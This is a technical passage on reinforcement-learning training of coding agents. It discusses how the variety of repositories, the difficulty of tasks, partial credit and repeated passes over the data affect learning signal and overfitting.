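Varied training tasks give an agent fewer regularities to exploit. If 1,000 tasks come from ten repositories, the agent sees each repository about 100 times on average, and remembering where things are will often help. If they come from 500 repositories, it sees each one about twice, and a general way of exploring a repository is more useful. Mixing small fixes with large features and varying the harness help for the same reason.

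This argument is hard to check against existing runs. Surge AI's agent trained on two quite different kinds of task and improved on both. But Liufu and colleagues' agent trained on only ten repositories, and its gain also carried over to other tasks. A direct test would keep the number and difficulty of tasks fixed, vary the number of repositories, and compare the gains on new projects.

Difficulty determines how many of the tasks the agent learns from. With a pass/fail reward and eight attempts per task, if the agent solves each of 1,000 tasks 5% of the time, only about 340 of them produce a signal in each pass through the data. The agent fails all eight attempts at the others, so they give no signal. Nearly all the updates may therefore come from a few projects of middling difficulty, even when the training set looks large and varied. Counting the tasks that produced a signal, by repository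 and type, would reveal this.

Partial credit lets training use more of the hard tasks, so it might reduce overfitting as well as speed up learning, though nobody seems to have measured its effect on overfitting. A teacher's guidance on tasks the model can't quite solve could do the same.

Training repeatedly on the same tasks also raises the risk of overfitting. Surge AI's run took 108 steps of 16 tasks each, or 1,728 in total, so the model saw most of its 1,700 tasks only once and had little opportunity to memorise them. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, longer training kept raising the pass@1 rate on the training problems, from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. A designer who trains for several passes could test saved versions of the model on unseen repositories and stop when performance on them levels off, even if the training reward is still rising. The final check then needs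 different repositories, because the first set influenced the choice of model.
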